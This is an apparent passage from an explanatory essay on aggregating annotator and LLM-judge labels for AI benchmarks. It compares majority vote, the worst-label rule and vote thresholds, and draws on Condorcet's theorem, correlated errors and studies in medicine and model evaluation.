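A builder should publish the full table of labels for each pair of annotators, because it shows who disagrees with whom and in which direction. Readers can calculate kappa from the table, but different tables can have the same kappa. For three or more annotators, the number of items with each pattern of votes is also useful, and releasing the individual votes is better still.

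Landis and Koch's example shows why the direction of disagreement matters. Two neurologists, one from Winnipeg and one from New Orleans, gave the same diagnosis to only 43% of 149 Winnipeg patients. Much of the disagreement was in one direction. For 33 patients, the Winnipeg neurologist diagnosed certain multiple sclerosis and the New Orleans neurologist only probable, while the reverse happened for 5. Landis and Koch tested for this kind of difference separately from kappa, but people who use their scale often skip that test.

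Kappa can be higher when one annotator is much stricter than the other. Shankar and Bangdiwala compare two tables in which the annotators agree on 60 of 100 items. In the first, one annotator uses the favourable label 60 times and the other 70 times, and kappa is 0.13. In the second, the counts are 60 and 30, and kappa is 0.26. The larger gap in strictness lowers the agreement expected by chance, so the same 60 agreements give a higher kappa.

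Each annotator's rate of unfavourable labels shows such gaps directly. The rates are especially important under the worst-label rule, because they show whether one person is deciding most of the unfavourable labels. In Afrasyab's sample, one clinician judged 48% of the replies inappropriate and the other 30%. Since the two agreed on 37 of the 50 replies, these rates imply that the first clinician was stricter in 11 of the 13 disagreements. Taking the worse of their two labels would make 26 replies inappropriate, including all 24 that the first clinician judged inappropriate. The gold labels would therefore differ from that clinician's labels on only two replies.

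A builder cannot tell from the rates whether the strict annotator is perceptive or merely harsh. To find out, the builder has to check a sample of disagreements against a trusted reference, or at least ask the annotator to explain the objections. Checking some unanimous items also helps, because annotators who make the same mistake will agree. Having annotators label some items twice can separate careless slips from stable differences. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes an evaluation in which annotators answered five questions twice, so the researchers could measure each person's consistency as well as the group's agreement.

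Agreement and kappa should also cover the same items. Norman and colleagues report that judges matched human preferences on 79% to 85% of items in the MT-Bench benchmark, but that their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because there are three labels ("first answer", "second answer" and "tie"). But if chance agreement were one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Their agreement figure leaves out items that humans called ties, and the kappa probably includes them, which would explain much of the remaining gap. The judges may therefore have been poor at recognising ties. A table comparing their labels with the humans' would show whether they were.

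The report should also describe the annotators' working conditions. James notes that tight deadlines can push annotators towards superficial judgements and raise agreement for the wrong reasons. In a task like MacGyver's, rushed annotators are unlikely to search for a better solution, so they could agree that almost every solution is efficient.

### The case for modelling annotators

Agreement figures describe a whole set of labels and don't identify which individual labels are doubtful. Passonneau and Carpenter argue that builders should also use the labels to estimate each annotator's pattern of errors. They used the Dawid–Skene model, a standard statistical method from 1979, which estimates how often each annotator confuses one label with another and attaches a probability to every gold label.

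Passonneau and Carpenter tested the approach on 45 English words with several meanings, such as "date" and "help". For each word, annotators chose the dictionary meaning it had in each of about 1,000 sentences. An earlier project had given this task to trained students. Most sentences had a label from only one student, but two to four students labelled a sample of 100 sentences per word to measure agreement. Passonneau and Carpenter collected 20 to 25 labels per sentence from workers on Mechanical Turk and fitted the model to those.

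The students' agreement had been low for many words, with a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.50 for 20 of the 45. Yet for 42 of the 45 words, the model gave at least 80% of the sentences a label with an estimated probability of being correct above 99%. For "help", the students' alpha was 0.26, but 81% of the sentences had a label above that 99% threshold. The crowdsourced labels also cost less, at about $0.33 per gold label against $0.70 for the students'.

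The comparison does not show how much the model helped. Alpha measured agreement between individual students, whereas the model's probabilities drew on 20 or more votes per sentence. Many votes can produce a reliable label even when any two voters often disagree, and a simple majority vote would also have benefited from having that many. Passonneau and Carpenter had no trusted reference labels for these sentences, so they could not check whether labels with an estimated probability of 99% were correct 99% of the time.

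The estimates also showed which meanings each worker overused, and this can help a builder find faults in the label definitions. For the verb "meet", the trained annotator chose "fill or meet a want or need" in 19% of cases where most of the workers' votes went to "satisfy a condition or restriction". The next version of the dictionary dropped the second meaning. The two definitions had probably overlapped too much for any annotator, however skilled, to separate them reliably.

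The model has the same weakness as kappa when annotators share mistakes. It assumes that, given the true label, one annotator's error makes another's no more likely. If nearly all the annotators overlook the same shorter solution, the model will count their agreement as strong evidence that the longer one is efficient. Passonneau and Carpenter acknowledge that modeling each item's difficulty separately would be more realistic and would make the estimates less certain.

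## When is the worst label more accurate than the majority's?

With three annotators and two labels, the worst-label rule is more accurate when a lone objector is more likely to be right than wrong. In the running example, this is true only when more than about 27% of the solutions are inefficient. That threshold assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. If they all overlook the same better solutions, majority vote is more accurate no matter how common inefficient solutions are.

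### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for majority vote goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern version, in which voters choose between two answers, one of which is correct. If each voter is right independently and with the same probability, above one half, the majority becomes more likely to be right as voters join (keeping the number odd to avoid ties), and its accuracy approaches 100%.

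If three annotators are each right with probability p, all three are right with probability p³, and exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p). Adding these gives the majority's accuracy.

Probability that the majority is right = p²(3 − 2p)

If three annotators label an item independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability 0.648 at p = 0.6, so voting helps. At p = 0.4, the majority is right with probability 0.352, so one annotator picked at random would do better.

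Annotators who are right most of the time can still be wrong more often than right on some items. Suppose they are right 90% of the time on seven items out of ten, but only 30% of the time on the other three, which need rare knowledge. Their average accuracy is 72%, and putting that into the formula gives 81% for a majority of three. The real figure is about 75%, because voting raises accuracy on the easy items to 97% and lowers it on the hard ones to 22%. A very large panel would get all the easy items right and all the hard ones wrong, so it would score 70%, slightly worse than a single annotator.

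Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, give a real example of an item that the majority gets wrong. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and most said yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who said yes probably knew only that Philadelphia is a large, historic city in the state, while those who said no probably also knew about Harrisburg.

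A study of art prices shows that a majority vote can be much less accurate than the average voter. Art professionals judged whether 20th-century works were worth more than $30,000. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of being right, but the majority was right only 10% of the time. Professionals know that expensive works are rare, so they tend to guess a low price when they don't recognise a work, and a vote counts this shared knowledge once for every professional.

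Majority vote does better when mistakes don't lean towards any particular label. Vilone (2022), in *Noise and Fluctuations Can Undermine the Efficiency of Majority Rule*, simulated groups of five that sorted items into five categories, with every wrong category equally likely. The most common answer was right more often than a randomly chosen member's, for experts who were right 95% of the time and for volunteers who were right 50% of the time. For people who were right 20% of the time, no better than guessing, no rule helped. Vilone did not test a rule that favours one label, but such a rule would have had little benefit because the simulated mistakes favoured no label.

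### Why a lone objector might be right

Annotators who don't know a better solution tend to approve a mediocre one, as in the hotel pizza problem, so wrong votes on efficiency tend to be "efficient". An "inefficient" vote is therefore stronger evidence than an "efficient" vote, but majority vote counts them equally.

The case for the worst label is strongest if annotators object only when they know a more efficient solution that works. One objection then proves the solution inefficient, however many annotators disagree. The worst-label rule would never mark an efficient solution as inefficient, and it would miss an inefficient one only when every annotator did. It would therefore be at least as accurate as majority vote, however common inefficient solutions are.

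Annotators sometimes object by mistake, for example because they overlook a relevant detail. These false alarms weaken the case for trusting a lone objector, so the choice between the worst label and the majority vote depends on how often annotators raise false alarms compared with how often they miss real problems.

The argument also supports choosing the label that takes knowledge to give, which is not necessarily the worst one. For the art prices, that label was the high price, so taking the lowest estimate would have made the panel's bias worse.

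### The error rates of the two rules

Assume for now that three annotators make mistakes independently, each with miss rate m and false-alarm rate f. Majority vote is wrong when at least two annotators are, so Condorcet's formula applies with m or f in place of p. The worst-label rule misses an inefficient solution only if all three annotators miss it, but it wrongly faults an efficient one if any of them does.

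| Error | Majority vote | Worst-label rule |
|---|---|---|
| Miss | m²(3 − 2m) | m³ |
| False alarm | f²(3 − 2f) | 1 − (1 − f)³ |

In the running example, m is 0.5 and f is 0.05. Majority vote misses 50% of the inefficient solutions and wrongly faults 0.7% of the efficient ones. The worst-label rule misses 12.5% and wrongly faults 14.3%. Compared with a single annotator, majority vote doesn't reduce misses, which were the main problem, and nearly eliminates false alarms, which were already rare.

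The total share of wrong gold labels depends on the prevalence.

| Share of solutions that are inefficient | One annotator | Majority vote | Worst-label rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% wrong | 5.7% wrong | 14.1% wrong |
| 20% | 14.0% | 10.6% | 13.9% |
| 50% | 27.5% | 25.4% | 13.4% |
| 80% | 41.0% | 40.1% | 12.9% |

When 10% of solutions are inefficient, the worst-label rule is less accurate than using one annotator's label. Among 1,000 solutions, it catches about 37 inefficient ones that majority vote would miss, but it adds about 122 false alarms because 900 of the solutions are efficient.

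The worst-label rule's total error rate hardly changes with prevalence, because its two error rates happen to be similar. Majority vote's total error rate can range from 0.7% to 50%. The worst label is therefore safer for a builder who has annotators like these and doesn't know the prevalence.

### Where the break-even point lies

The two rules give different labels only when exactly one annotator objects. An inefficient solution gets exactly one objection with probability 3m²(1 − m), which is 37.5% in the running example. An efficient solution gets exactly one with probability 3f(1 − f)², which is about 13.5%. The worst-label rule is more accurate when lone objections to inefficient solutions outnumber lone objections to efficient ones.

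Break-even prevalence = f(1 − f)² / [m²(1 − m) + f(1 − f)²]

A lone objector who gives the worst label is more likely to be right than the majority when prevalence is above about 27%. The objector is right about 73% of the time at a prevalence of 50%, but only about 24% of the time at 10%.

A builder can also get this result by working out how much each vote should change the odds that a solution is inefficient. An "inefficient" vote is 10 times as likely for an inefficient solution as for an efficient one (0.5 against 0.05). An "efficient" vote is about 0.526 times as likely (0.5 against 0.95). A split of one objector and two approvers is therefore 10 × 0.526 × 0.526, or about 2.77, times as likely for an inefficient solution as for an efficient one. The builder multiplies the initial odds by this number. If the two kinds of solution are equally common, the odds become 2.77 to 1 that the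 objector is right. At 10% prevalence, the initial odds are 1 to 9, and the split raises them only to about 0.31 to 1.

The break-even prevalence rises steeply with the false-alarm rate f, from 13% at f = 0.02 to 39% at f = 0.10. Once f passes about 0.19, a solution that only one annotator calls inefficient is more likely to be efficient, even when half of all solutions are inefficient. Three independent annotators with the error rates of the *EduPanel* experts (0.56 for misses and 0.10 for false alarms) would have a break-even prevalence of about 37%.

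For the worst label to be more accurate, annotators must also miss many inefficient solutions. If they missed only 10%, two "efficient" votes would be strong evidence, and a single "inefficient" vote would usually be wrong at even odds. With f at 0.05, majority vote is more accurate at even odds whenever m is below about 0.24. Training annotators to search harder for better solutions can therefore remove the reason for using the worst label.

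In MacGyver's published labels, about 69% of GPT-4's feasible answers to solvable problems are marked "inefficient". If the true share had been 27%, the break-even point, three annotators like those in the running example would have produced only about 34% under the worst-label rule. Inefficient solutions were therefore probably common enough to favour the rule, though the workers may instead have raised many more false alarms than the example assumes.

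### How many objections should it take?

Majority vote and the worst-label rule both require a minimum number of unfavourable votes for an unfavourable gold label. With three annotators, the minimum is one under the worst-label rule and two under majority vote. Larger panels allow thresholds in between, and these can be much more accurate than either rule. The table gives the share of wrong gold labels in the running example when half the solutions are inefficient.

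| Votes needed for "inefficient" | 3 annotators | 5 annotators | 10 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (worst-label rule) | 13.4% | 12.9% | 20.1% |
| 2 | 25.4% (majority) | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 43.8% | 25.1% (majority) | 3.3% |
| 6 | – | – | 31.2% (majority) |

The worst-label rule gets worse in large panels because each extra annotator may raise a false alarm. It wrongly marks down 14% of efficient solutions with three annotators, 23% with five and 40% with ten. Under this rule, every item should have the same number of votes. Otherwise, an efficient solution with five votes is more likely to receive a bad label than one with three.

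*Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) explains why always using the majority label or always using the worst label can fail. Condorcet's theorem describes each voter by a single accuracy, which hides the difference between misses and false alarms. When the two rates differ, a large group can get nearly every item right if the share of votes needed to label an item bad lies between the voters' false-alarm rate and their hit rate (the share of bad items that each voter catches). In the running example, about 5% of a large panel would object to an efficient solution and about 50% to an inefficient one, so any threshold well between those figures separates efficient solutions from inefficient ones.

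Majority vote is at the upper edge of that range, so it misses half of the inefficient solutions however large the panel is (again assuming an odd number of annotators). If the annotators' miss rate were slightly above 0.5, a very large panel would miss nearly all the inefficient solutions. The worst-label rule requires only one objection, which is a share of 1/n in a panel of n annotators. That share drops below 5% once there are more than 20 people, and by then most of the efficient solutions receive at least one objection.

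The best threshold for the running example at even odds is about 22% of the votes in a large panel. One vote out of three (33%) is enough to meet it, but a panel of five works better with two votes because one is only 20%. Thresholds well below half have also worked in practice. Prelec and colleagues used people's predictions of each other's answers to correct the art professionals' votes, in effect lowering the share needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Consensus: Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations* that a threshold of four votes out of 14 worked best for a panel of model judges that rarely recognised bad answers.

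A vote threshold in the right range can reduce both misses and false alarms. In the running example, requiring two votes out of five lowers the miss rate from 50% for one annotator to 19%, and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 2%. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015), pooling radiologists' judgements improved both rates, with little further gain beyond about nine radiologists. With only three annotators at the running example's error rates, a builder can reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms.

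Marshall and colleagues also recommend a threshold below half when the condition that voters are looking for is rare, whereas low prevalence favours majority vote in the running example. The results differ because their voters adjust to the prevalence, while the running example keeps the rates of misses and false alarms fixed. People who know that bad items are rare become reluctant to object, so they miss more and raise fewer false alarms, and each objection becomes stronger evidence that the item is bad.

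Either assumption could hold for a benchmark. Annotators who have seen 50 good solutions in a row may start to expect another one. A builder should therefore measure miss and false-alarm rates on a sample with the same mix of items as the benchmark. Rates from a training exercise where half the items are bad may not apply to the benchmark.

### What if the labels have an order?

When annotators choose among "efficient", "inefficient" and "infeasible", three people can give three different labels, leaving no majority. A common extension of majority vote is the median, the middle label after sorting the votes from best to worst. With one vote for each label, the median is "inefficient" and the worst label is "infeasible".

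Taking the median is equivalent to a majority vote at each step of the scale. With three annotators, the median is "inefficient" or worse only if at least two chose "inefficient" or worse, and it is "infeasible" only if at least two chose "infeasible". So if only one annotator knows a better solution, the other two still outvote them.

*Democracy without Enlightenment* (Morreau 2020) proves a version of Condorcet's theorem for median grades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the median becomes more accurate as independent graders join, provided that the difference between their chances of grading too high and too low is smaller than their chance of giving the correct grade. Graders can be right quite rarely, as long as their mistakes nearly balance. The condition holds exactly when fewer than half of the graders grade too high and fewer than half grade too low.

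Efficiency judgements can easily violate that condition. Suppose annotators call an inefficient solution efficient 60% of the time, inefficient 35% of the time and infeasible 5% of the time. The median of three labels is right about 34% of the time, slightly less often than one annotator. The worst of the three is right about 64% of the time. But the worst label is infeasible about 14% of the time, since one mistaken vote is enough.

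A builder could instead let one vote lower a solution from "efficient" to "inefficient" but require two votes for "infeasible". If two annotators vote "efficient" and one votes "infeasible", these thresholds give "inefficient", a label nobody chose. Asking about feasibility and efficiency separately avoids this.

### Accuracy and cost are different arguments

So far, every wrong label has counted equally. A builder may also choose the worst label because a miss does more harm than a false alarm, even if doing so produces more errors overall.

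At a prevalence of 10%, the odds that a lone objector is right are only 0.31 to 1 in the running example. Labelling the solution "inefficient" still does less expected harm if a miss is more than about 3.25 times as harmful as a false alarm. If a miss is five times as harmful, majority vote on 1,000 solutions makes 50 misses and about 7 false alarms, which together do as much harm as about 257 false alarms. The worst-label rule makes about 13 misses and 128 false alarms. That is two and a half times as many errors, but they do only as much harm as about 191 false alarms.

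This argument works well when the builder can easily replace a rejected item, as with MacGyver's gold answers, but less well when the labels determine a model's score.

The argument that some errors do more harm than others does not depend on annotators lacking knowledge, and it does not make the labels more accurate. In the 10% case, about three quarters of the solutions with a lone objector are efficient, yet the rule labels all of them inefficient. A builder who chooses the rule for this reason should tell users that the gold label is the cautious one, not the most probable one. Tian and colleagues defended the rule for MacGyver on grounds of accuracy, so it should be judged by whether it reduced the number of wrong labels.

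### What if annotators miss the same solutions?

The calculations above assume that annotators make mistakes independently, which is the weakest part of the case for the worst label. Annotators who work alone can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this to common causes, such as shared evidence, concepts and working conditions. Annotators can also share a gap in their knowledge. When most of them don't know enough to spot a problem, a lone objector is more worth trusting, but it is also more likely that nobody will object.

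The effect depends on which mistakes the annotators share. The next table uses the running example at a prevalence of 50%, where a single annotator gets 27.5% of labels wrong.

| Mistakes that all three annotators make on the same items | Majority vote | Worst-label rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% wrong | 13.4% wrong |
| Misses only | 25.4% | 32.1% |
| False alarms only | 27.5% | 8.8% |
| Both | 27.5% | 27.5% |

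If the annotators share all their misses, the worst-label rule corrects none of them and only adds false alarms. If they share only their false alarms, the rule does better than with independent mistakes, because three annotators then wrongly fault no more solutions than one does. If they share both, they always give the same label, so the two rules give the same result.

Real panels probably fall between these extremes. Suppose that some inefficient solutions have a better alternative that no annotator can think of, and that annotators find flaws in the remaining inefficient solutions independently. Each annotator still misses half of the inefficient solutions overall. At even odds, the worst label is more accurate than the majority's as long as the share of inefficient solutions that nobody can fault is below about 29%. Above that share, too few lone objectors are right to make up for the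 false alarms.

MacGyver's workers had an average kappa of 0.71, while two independent annotators like those in the running example would have a kappa of about 0.25 at a prevalence of 50%. MacGyver's average covers several questions, and workers agreed less about efficiency, but the gap suggests that they made fewer mistakes than the example's annotators, shared more of them, or both. Lone objectors would then be less common than in the example, and the worst-label rule would change fewer labels.

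### How much is a panel worth?

Researchers often summarise shared errors with an effective panel size. For n annotators whose errors have an average correlation of ρ (the Greek letter rho), it is:

Effective panel size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The panel's effective size falls from its full size when the correlation between annotators, ρ, is 0 to one annotator when ρ is 1. As the panel grows, its effective size approaches 1/ρ, so a panel with a correlation of 0.25 can never be equivalent to more than four independent annotators.

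*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied the formula to ten model judges that chose the better of two answers. The judges were five small models with downloadable weights, each used with two styles of prompt. On 1,133 pairs with trusted labels, their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

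*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found even more overlap among nine models that judged whether one sentence followed from another. Together, they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority label was right on 72% of items, compared with about 94% in a simulation with the same individual error rates but independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli treated the majority label from 100 human annotators as correct, so some of these errors may be items where the models were right and most annotators were wrong, or items with no clear answer.

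People seem to share fewer errors than models do. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones on the same kinds of items. By the same formula, three would be equivalent to roughly 2.3 to 2.6. But the estimate treats annotators as interchangeable, and the items test ordinary reading. People might share more of their errors on a task that depends on thinking of an unusual use for an iron.

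The effective size describes how much the average of the votes would vary by chance. Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, predicted that accuracy with a formula that gives each item its own probability of a correct vote and makes those probabilities more spread out when errors are more correlated. They tested the formula on repeated votes from the same model. On one benchmark, the typical prediction error was 7.8 percentage points when they assumed the votes were independent and 0.8 points with their formula. Extra votes from the same model barely improved accuracy. One small model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

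A builder also cannot choose between the rules from correlation alone. In the earlier example with solutions that nobody can fault, the worst-label rule loses its advantage at even odds when the correlation between two annotators' misses reaches about 0.40. If the misses follow the pattern in Yang and colleagues' formula, the rule keeps its advantage until the correlation reaches about 0.64. The two cases have the same miss and false-alarm rates but differ in how often exactly one annotator notices the problem.

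A low correlation between votes can make a panel look more reliable than it is. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues reversed the trusted labels on up to 20% of pairs, choosing pairs where judges with a strong position bias had favoured the answer that the reversal made wrong. The majority became less reliable, but the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07. The formula for the equivalent number of independent judges would have given 6.0, up from 3.4.

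To choose between majority vote and the worst label, the builder needs to know how strongly errors overlap among the truly bad items and, separately, among the truly good ones, because an average over all items mixes the two. Kohli calculated the effective size separately for each true label, and it ranged from 1.85 to 2.40. On 51 of 1,000 items, all nine judges were wrong, and about half of their mistakes on those items were false claims that one sentence contradicted the other. If "contradiction" were the unfavourable label, these would be shared false alarms, which no threshold on the number of votes could remove.

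Annotators with different knowledge are more useful than additional annotators with the same knowledge. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to six leading ones, the panel's effective size doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% alone, so independence did not fully make up for weaker judges. The builder of a benchmark like MacGyver might recruit a cook, a mechanic and a gardener, who would be less likely to overlook the same solution than three people with similar experience. But each might also raise more false alarms about problems outside their own field.

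## What do tests against a trusted reference show?

The running example uses invented error rates, but several studies have measured real ones by comparing a panel's labels with a trusted reference, meaning labels from a more reliable source, such as a long discussion among experts or a full set of software tests. In most of these studies, majority vote passed many items that deserved the unfavourable label, and a rule that needed fewer objections caught more of them. But with a large panel of model judges, rejecting an item on one objection was usually too strict, and on one set of programs even majority vote rejected too many. None of the studies tested judgements of efficiency like those in MacGyver.

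### Eye specialists who overlooked small lesions

The closest thing to a direct test with people comes from medicine. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared several ways of grading photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. Its signs include microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that may each fill a pixel or less when the photograph is reduced to 299 by 299 pixels. An annotator can easily overlook a lesion that small, much as a MacGyver worker can fail to think of a better solution.

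Three retina specialists graded the images independently on a five-point scale: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative (the most advanced stage). They then discussed every image they disagreed on until all three accepted one grade. This consensus served as the reference for 1,813 images clear enough to grade.

Before the discussion, each specialist recognised only 74–82% of the cases of moderate or worse disease, but wrongly reported it in fewer than 1% of the other images. As in the running example, there were many misses and few false alarms. The majority of the three caught more cases, 88.1%, but still missed 25 of 210. On the full scale, the majority's grade was too mild for 97 images and too severe for 16, so 86% of the discussion's corrections were to a more severe grade, as one would expect if a lone objector had often seen a lesion that the other two had overlooked.

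Three general ophthalmologists, who took no part in the discussion, graded the same images. Their errors were less one-sided: the majority grade was too mild for 113 images and too severe for 79. A specialist then looked for the cause of each error. The most common cause was a missed microaneurysm, which nearly always made the grade too mild. The next was confusion over artifacts, such as marks left by dust on the lens, which made the grade too severe in 33 of 39 cases.

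Majority vote can also reduce both kinds of error. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports a test in which trained reviewers looked for content that broke a platform's rules, with labels from subject experts as the reference. In two policy areas, the majority of three reviewers scored 3.4 and 2.7 points higher than a single reviewer on F1, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that were right. A majority of three language models caught more violations than a single model and raised fewer false alarms. According to the paper, this was because individual models made different mistakes in both directions, so when one was wrong, the other two could outvote it.

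### Would the worst grade have been more accurate?

Krause and colleagues did not test the worst-label rule, but their figures allow an estimate of how well it would detect moderate or worse disease. The simplest calculation assumes that the three specialists made their errors independently. All three would then miss the same case about 1.2% of the time, or in about 2 of the 210 cases. At least one would raise a false alarm on about 2.3% of the 1,603 other images, or about 37. Taking the worst grade would therefore cut misses from 25 to 2 but raise false alarms from 10 to 37, so total errors would hardly change.

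The assumption that specialists err independently seems reasonable for the misses. Independent specialists with these miss rates would have produced about 28 majority misses, close to the actual 25. But the assumption is badly wrong for the false alarms, because independent specialists would have produced fewer than one majority false alarm, and there were 10. Some of these may come from flaws in the photographs, such as dust on the lens, which can mislead everyone who looks at them.

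The worst-label rule produces fewer false alarms when specialists raise them on the same images. In the published figures, the three specialists raised about 37 false alarms between them. At least two of them raised one on each of the 10 images that the majority got wrong, which leaves at most about 17 for other images. Taking the worst grade would therefore have produced at most about 27 false alarms, or about 17 if all three specialists were wrong about each of the 10 images.

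The table applies the same reasoning to the ophthalmologists. Only the majority rows are observed results.

| Annotators and rule | Misses | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, majority vote | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| Specialists, worst grade, if all errors were independent | 2 | 37 | 39 |
| Specialists, worst grade, allowing for shared false alarms | 2 | 17–27 | 19–29 |
| Ophthalmologists, majority vote | 34 | 31 | 65 |
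| Ophthalmologists, worst grade, if all errors were independent | 3 | 87 | 90 |
| Ophthalmologists, worst grade, allowing for shared false alarms | 3 | 43–57 | 46–60 |

Using the worst grade would probably have been somewhat more accurate for both groups, even though only 12% of the images showed moderate or worse disease. By these estimates, when only one specialist reported such disease, that specialist was right between 57% and 77% of the time.

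The result for the specialists is weaker evidence because the same three people produced the reference, and they discussed only the images they had disagreed on. If all three gave an image the same grade and it was too mild, that grade went into the reference as correct. The true number of cases that all three missed could therefore be well above two. The ophthalmologists' results are a fairer test because their agreement could not determine the reference grade, although the reference would still omit any lesion that every specialist overlooked.

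The choice of reference also affected how much an AI model seemed to improve. Krause and colleagues scored models by how well they ranked diseased eyes above healthier ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For mild or worse disease, sharper images raised the score by less than 0.01 when the reference was the majority grade, but from 0.952 to 0.984 when it was the consensus. This is probably because sharper images reveal small lesions that the majority had overlooked, and finding a lesion doesn't raise a model's score if the eye is labeled healthy.

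### Fourteen model judges and a four-vote veto

Model judges can be more lenient than the eye specialists were. In the study with the four-vote threshold, Jain and colleagues had 14 language models comment on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judge whether each comment was valid. Human experts labelled the almost 6,000 comments written by six of the models and found about 7.5% invalid.

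Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. The strictest judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments but also about 16% of the valid ones. Majority vote did not correct the leniency and rejected only 19.2% of the invalid comments. When four rejections were enough to reject a comment, the panel rejected 30.9% of the invalid comments and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones.

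Jain and colleagues estimated what share of each model's comments were valid. Some verdicts were missing because judges had not followed the required format, and the team recovered many of them by matching the text more loosely. After this repair, the estimates from majority vote were wrong by up to 4.8 percentage points, and those from the four-vote veto by up to 2.8. The veto was also much less sensitive to missing verdicts than majority vote, which had been wrong by up to 14.8 points before the repair.

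An estimate of the share of invalid comments can improve without the labels improving. The published rates imply that the veto missed about 310 invalid comments and wrongly rejected about 250 valid ones. These errors nearly cancel out in the count, so the estimate of the share is good, but about 560 labels are wrong. Calling every comment valid would have produced only about 450 wrong labels.

The veto may have produced worse labels than majority vote. It caught about 53 invalid comments that majority vote missed, so it was more accurate only if it added fewer than 53 false alarms. That would require majority vote to have accepted less than about 96.5% of the valid comments. Jain and colleagues do not report majority vote's acceptance rate, but most individual judges accepted more than 96%, and a majority of them probably accepted more still. The four-vote veto's result is therefore good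 evidence for using a lower threshold to get an overall score, but weak evidence for using one to label each item correctly.

The worst-label rule would have been far too harsh. The 14 judges unanimously accepted only about 58% of the valid comments. Missing verdicts may explain part of the other 42%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's objections alone would have removed about 890 valid comments, roughly twice the number of invalid comments in the set. The rule would have put the share of valid comments at 80% or lower, when the true share was about 92%.

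At the other extreme, a little over a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges, so no voting threshold could have caught them. Weighting the votes is unlikely to solve this either. In Kohli's tests of nine judges, weighting each judge by its accuracy or fitting the Dawid–Skene model closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected if the judges' errors were independent.

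Jain and colleagues also needed the human labels to learn that four was the right number of votes. Someone with the same 14 judges but no trusted reference would have had no good reason to choose four over two or seven. When the team tested the veto on models held out from the calibration, using the unrepaired data, its largest error was 4.4 points.

They got better results by using the human labels to correct for each judge's leniency. The method starts from the share of a model's comments that a judge should accept:

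Share accepted = s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − r)

Here s is the share of comments that are truly valid, a is the share of valid comments that the judge accepts, and r is the share of invalid comments that it rejects. If a judge has a = 0.96 and r = 0.25, and accepts 94% of a new model's comments, then s is about 0.90, so the judge's 94% is about four points too high. Jain and colleagues used a form of regression to fit this equation to all 14 judges and all 14 models at once.

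With no human labels, the regression was wrong by up to 15.8 points, much worse than the veto. With labels for one model's comments, it did about as well as the veto. With labels for five models, its largest error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points. The regression assumes that a judge is equally lenient towards every model, which may not hold if a new model makes subtler mistakes. It also estimates only the overall share, so it cannot give a builder a gold label for each item.

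### Rejecting a proof after one objection

One serious error invalidates a mathematical proof, so proofs are a natural use for the worst-label rule. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, had a language model check the same proof several times and rejected the proof if any check found an error. They compared this rule with majority vote on 300 solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, using human grades as the reference. More checks steadily improved the results under the worst-label rule but made almost no difference under majority vote.

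Their explanation resembles the one for MacGyver. Errors are hard to find, so most checks miss them, and a majority vote will too. But when a model does report an error, it usually gives a sound reason.

A more elaborate version of the method checks the whole proof first, then smaller and smaller parts. With GPT-5-mini on the full set of 1,000 solutions, it rejected 82% of the invalid proofs and accepted 85% of the valid ones, while a single check rejected about 66% and accepted 92%. Huang and colleagues' main measure weights these two rates equally, regardless of what share of the proofs is invalid. At these rates, this version would make fewer errors than a single check only if more than about 30% of the proofs were invalid.

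Huang and colleagues examined apparent false alarms, cases in which a model had rejected a proof that the human graders had accepted. Some of the rejections turned out to be correct.

| Model that rejected the proof | Serious error that the graders had missed | Minor error | No real error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

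The three stronger models had usually found a real error, but the small Qwen model had nearly always misunderstood the proof. The team classified these cases itself, and whether a minor error should count is a judgement call. Even so, the table shows how any such test can mislead. If the people who made the reference missed errors, a judge that finds them will seem to raise false alarms, and the worst-label rule will look less accurate than it is.

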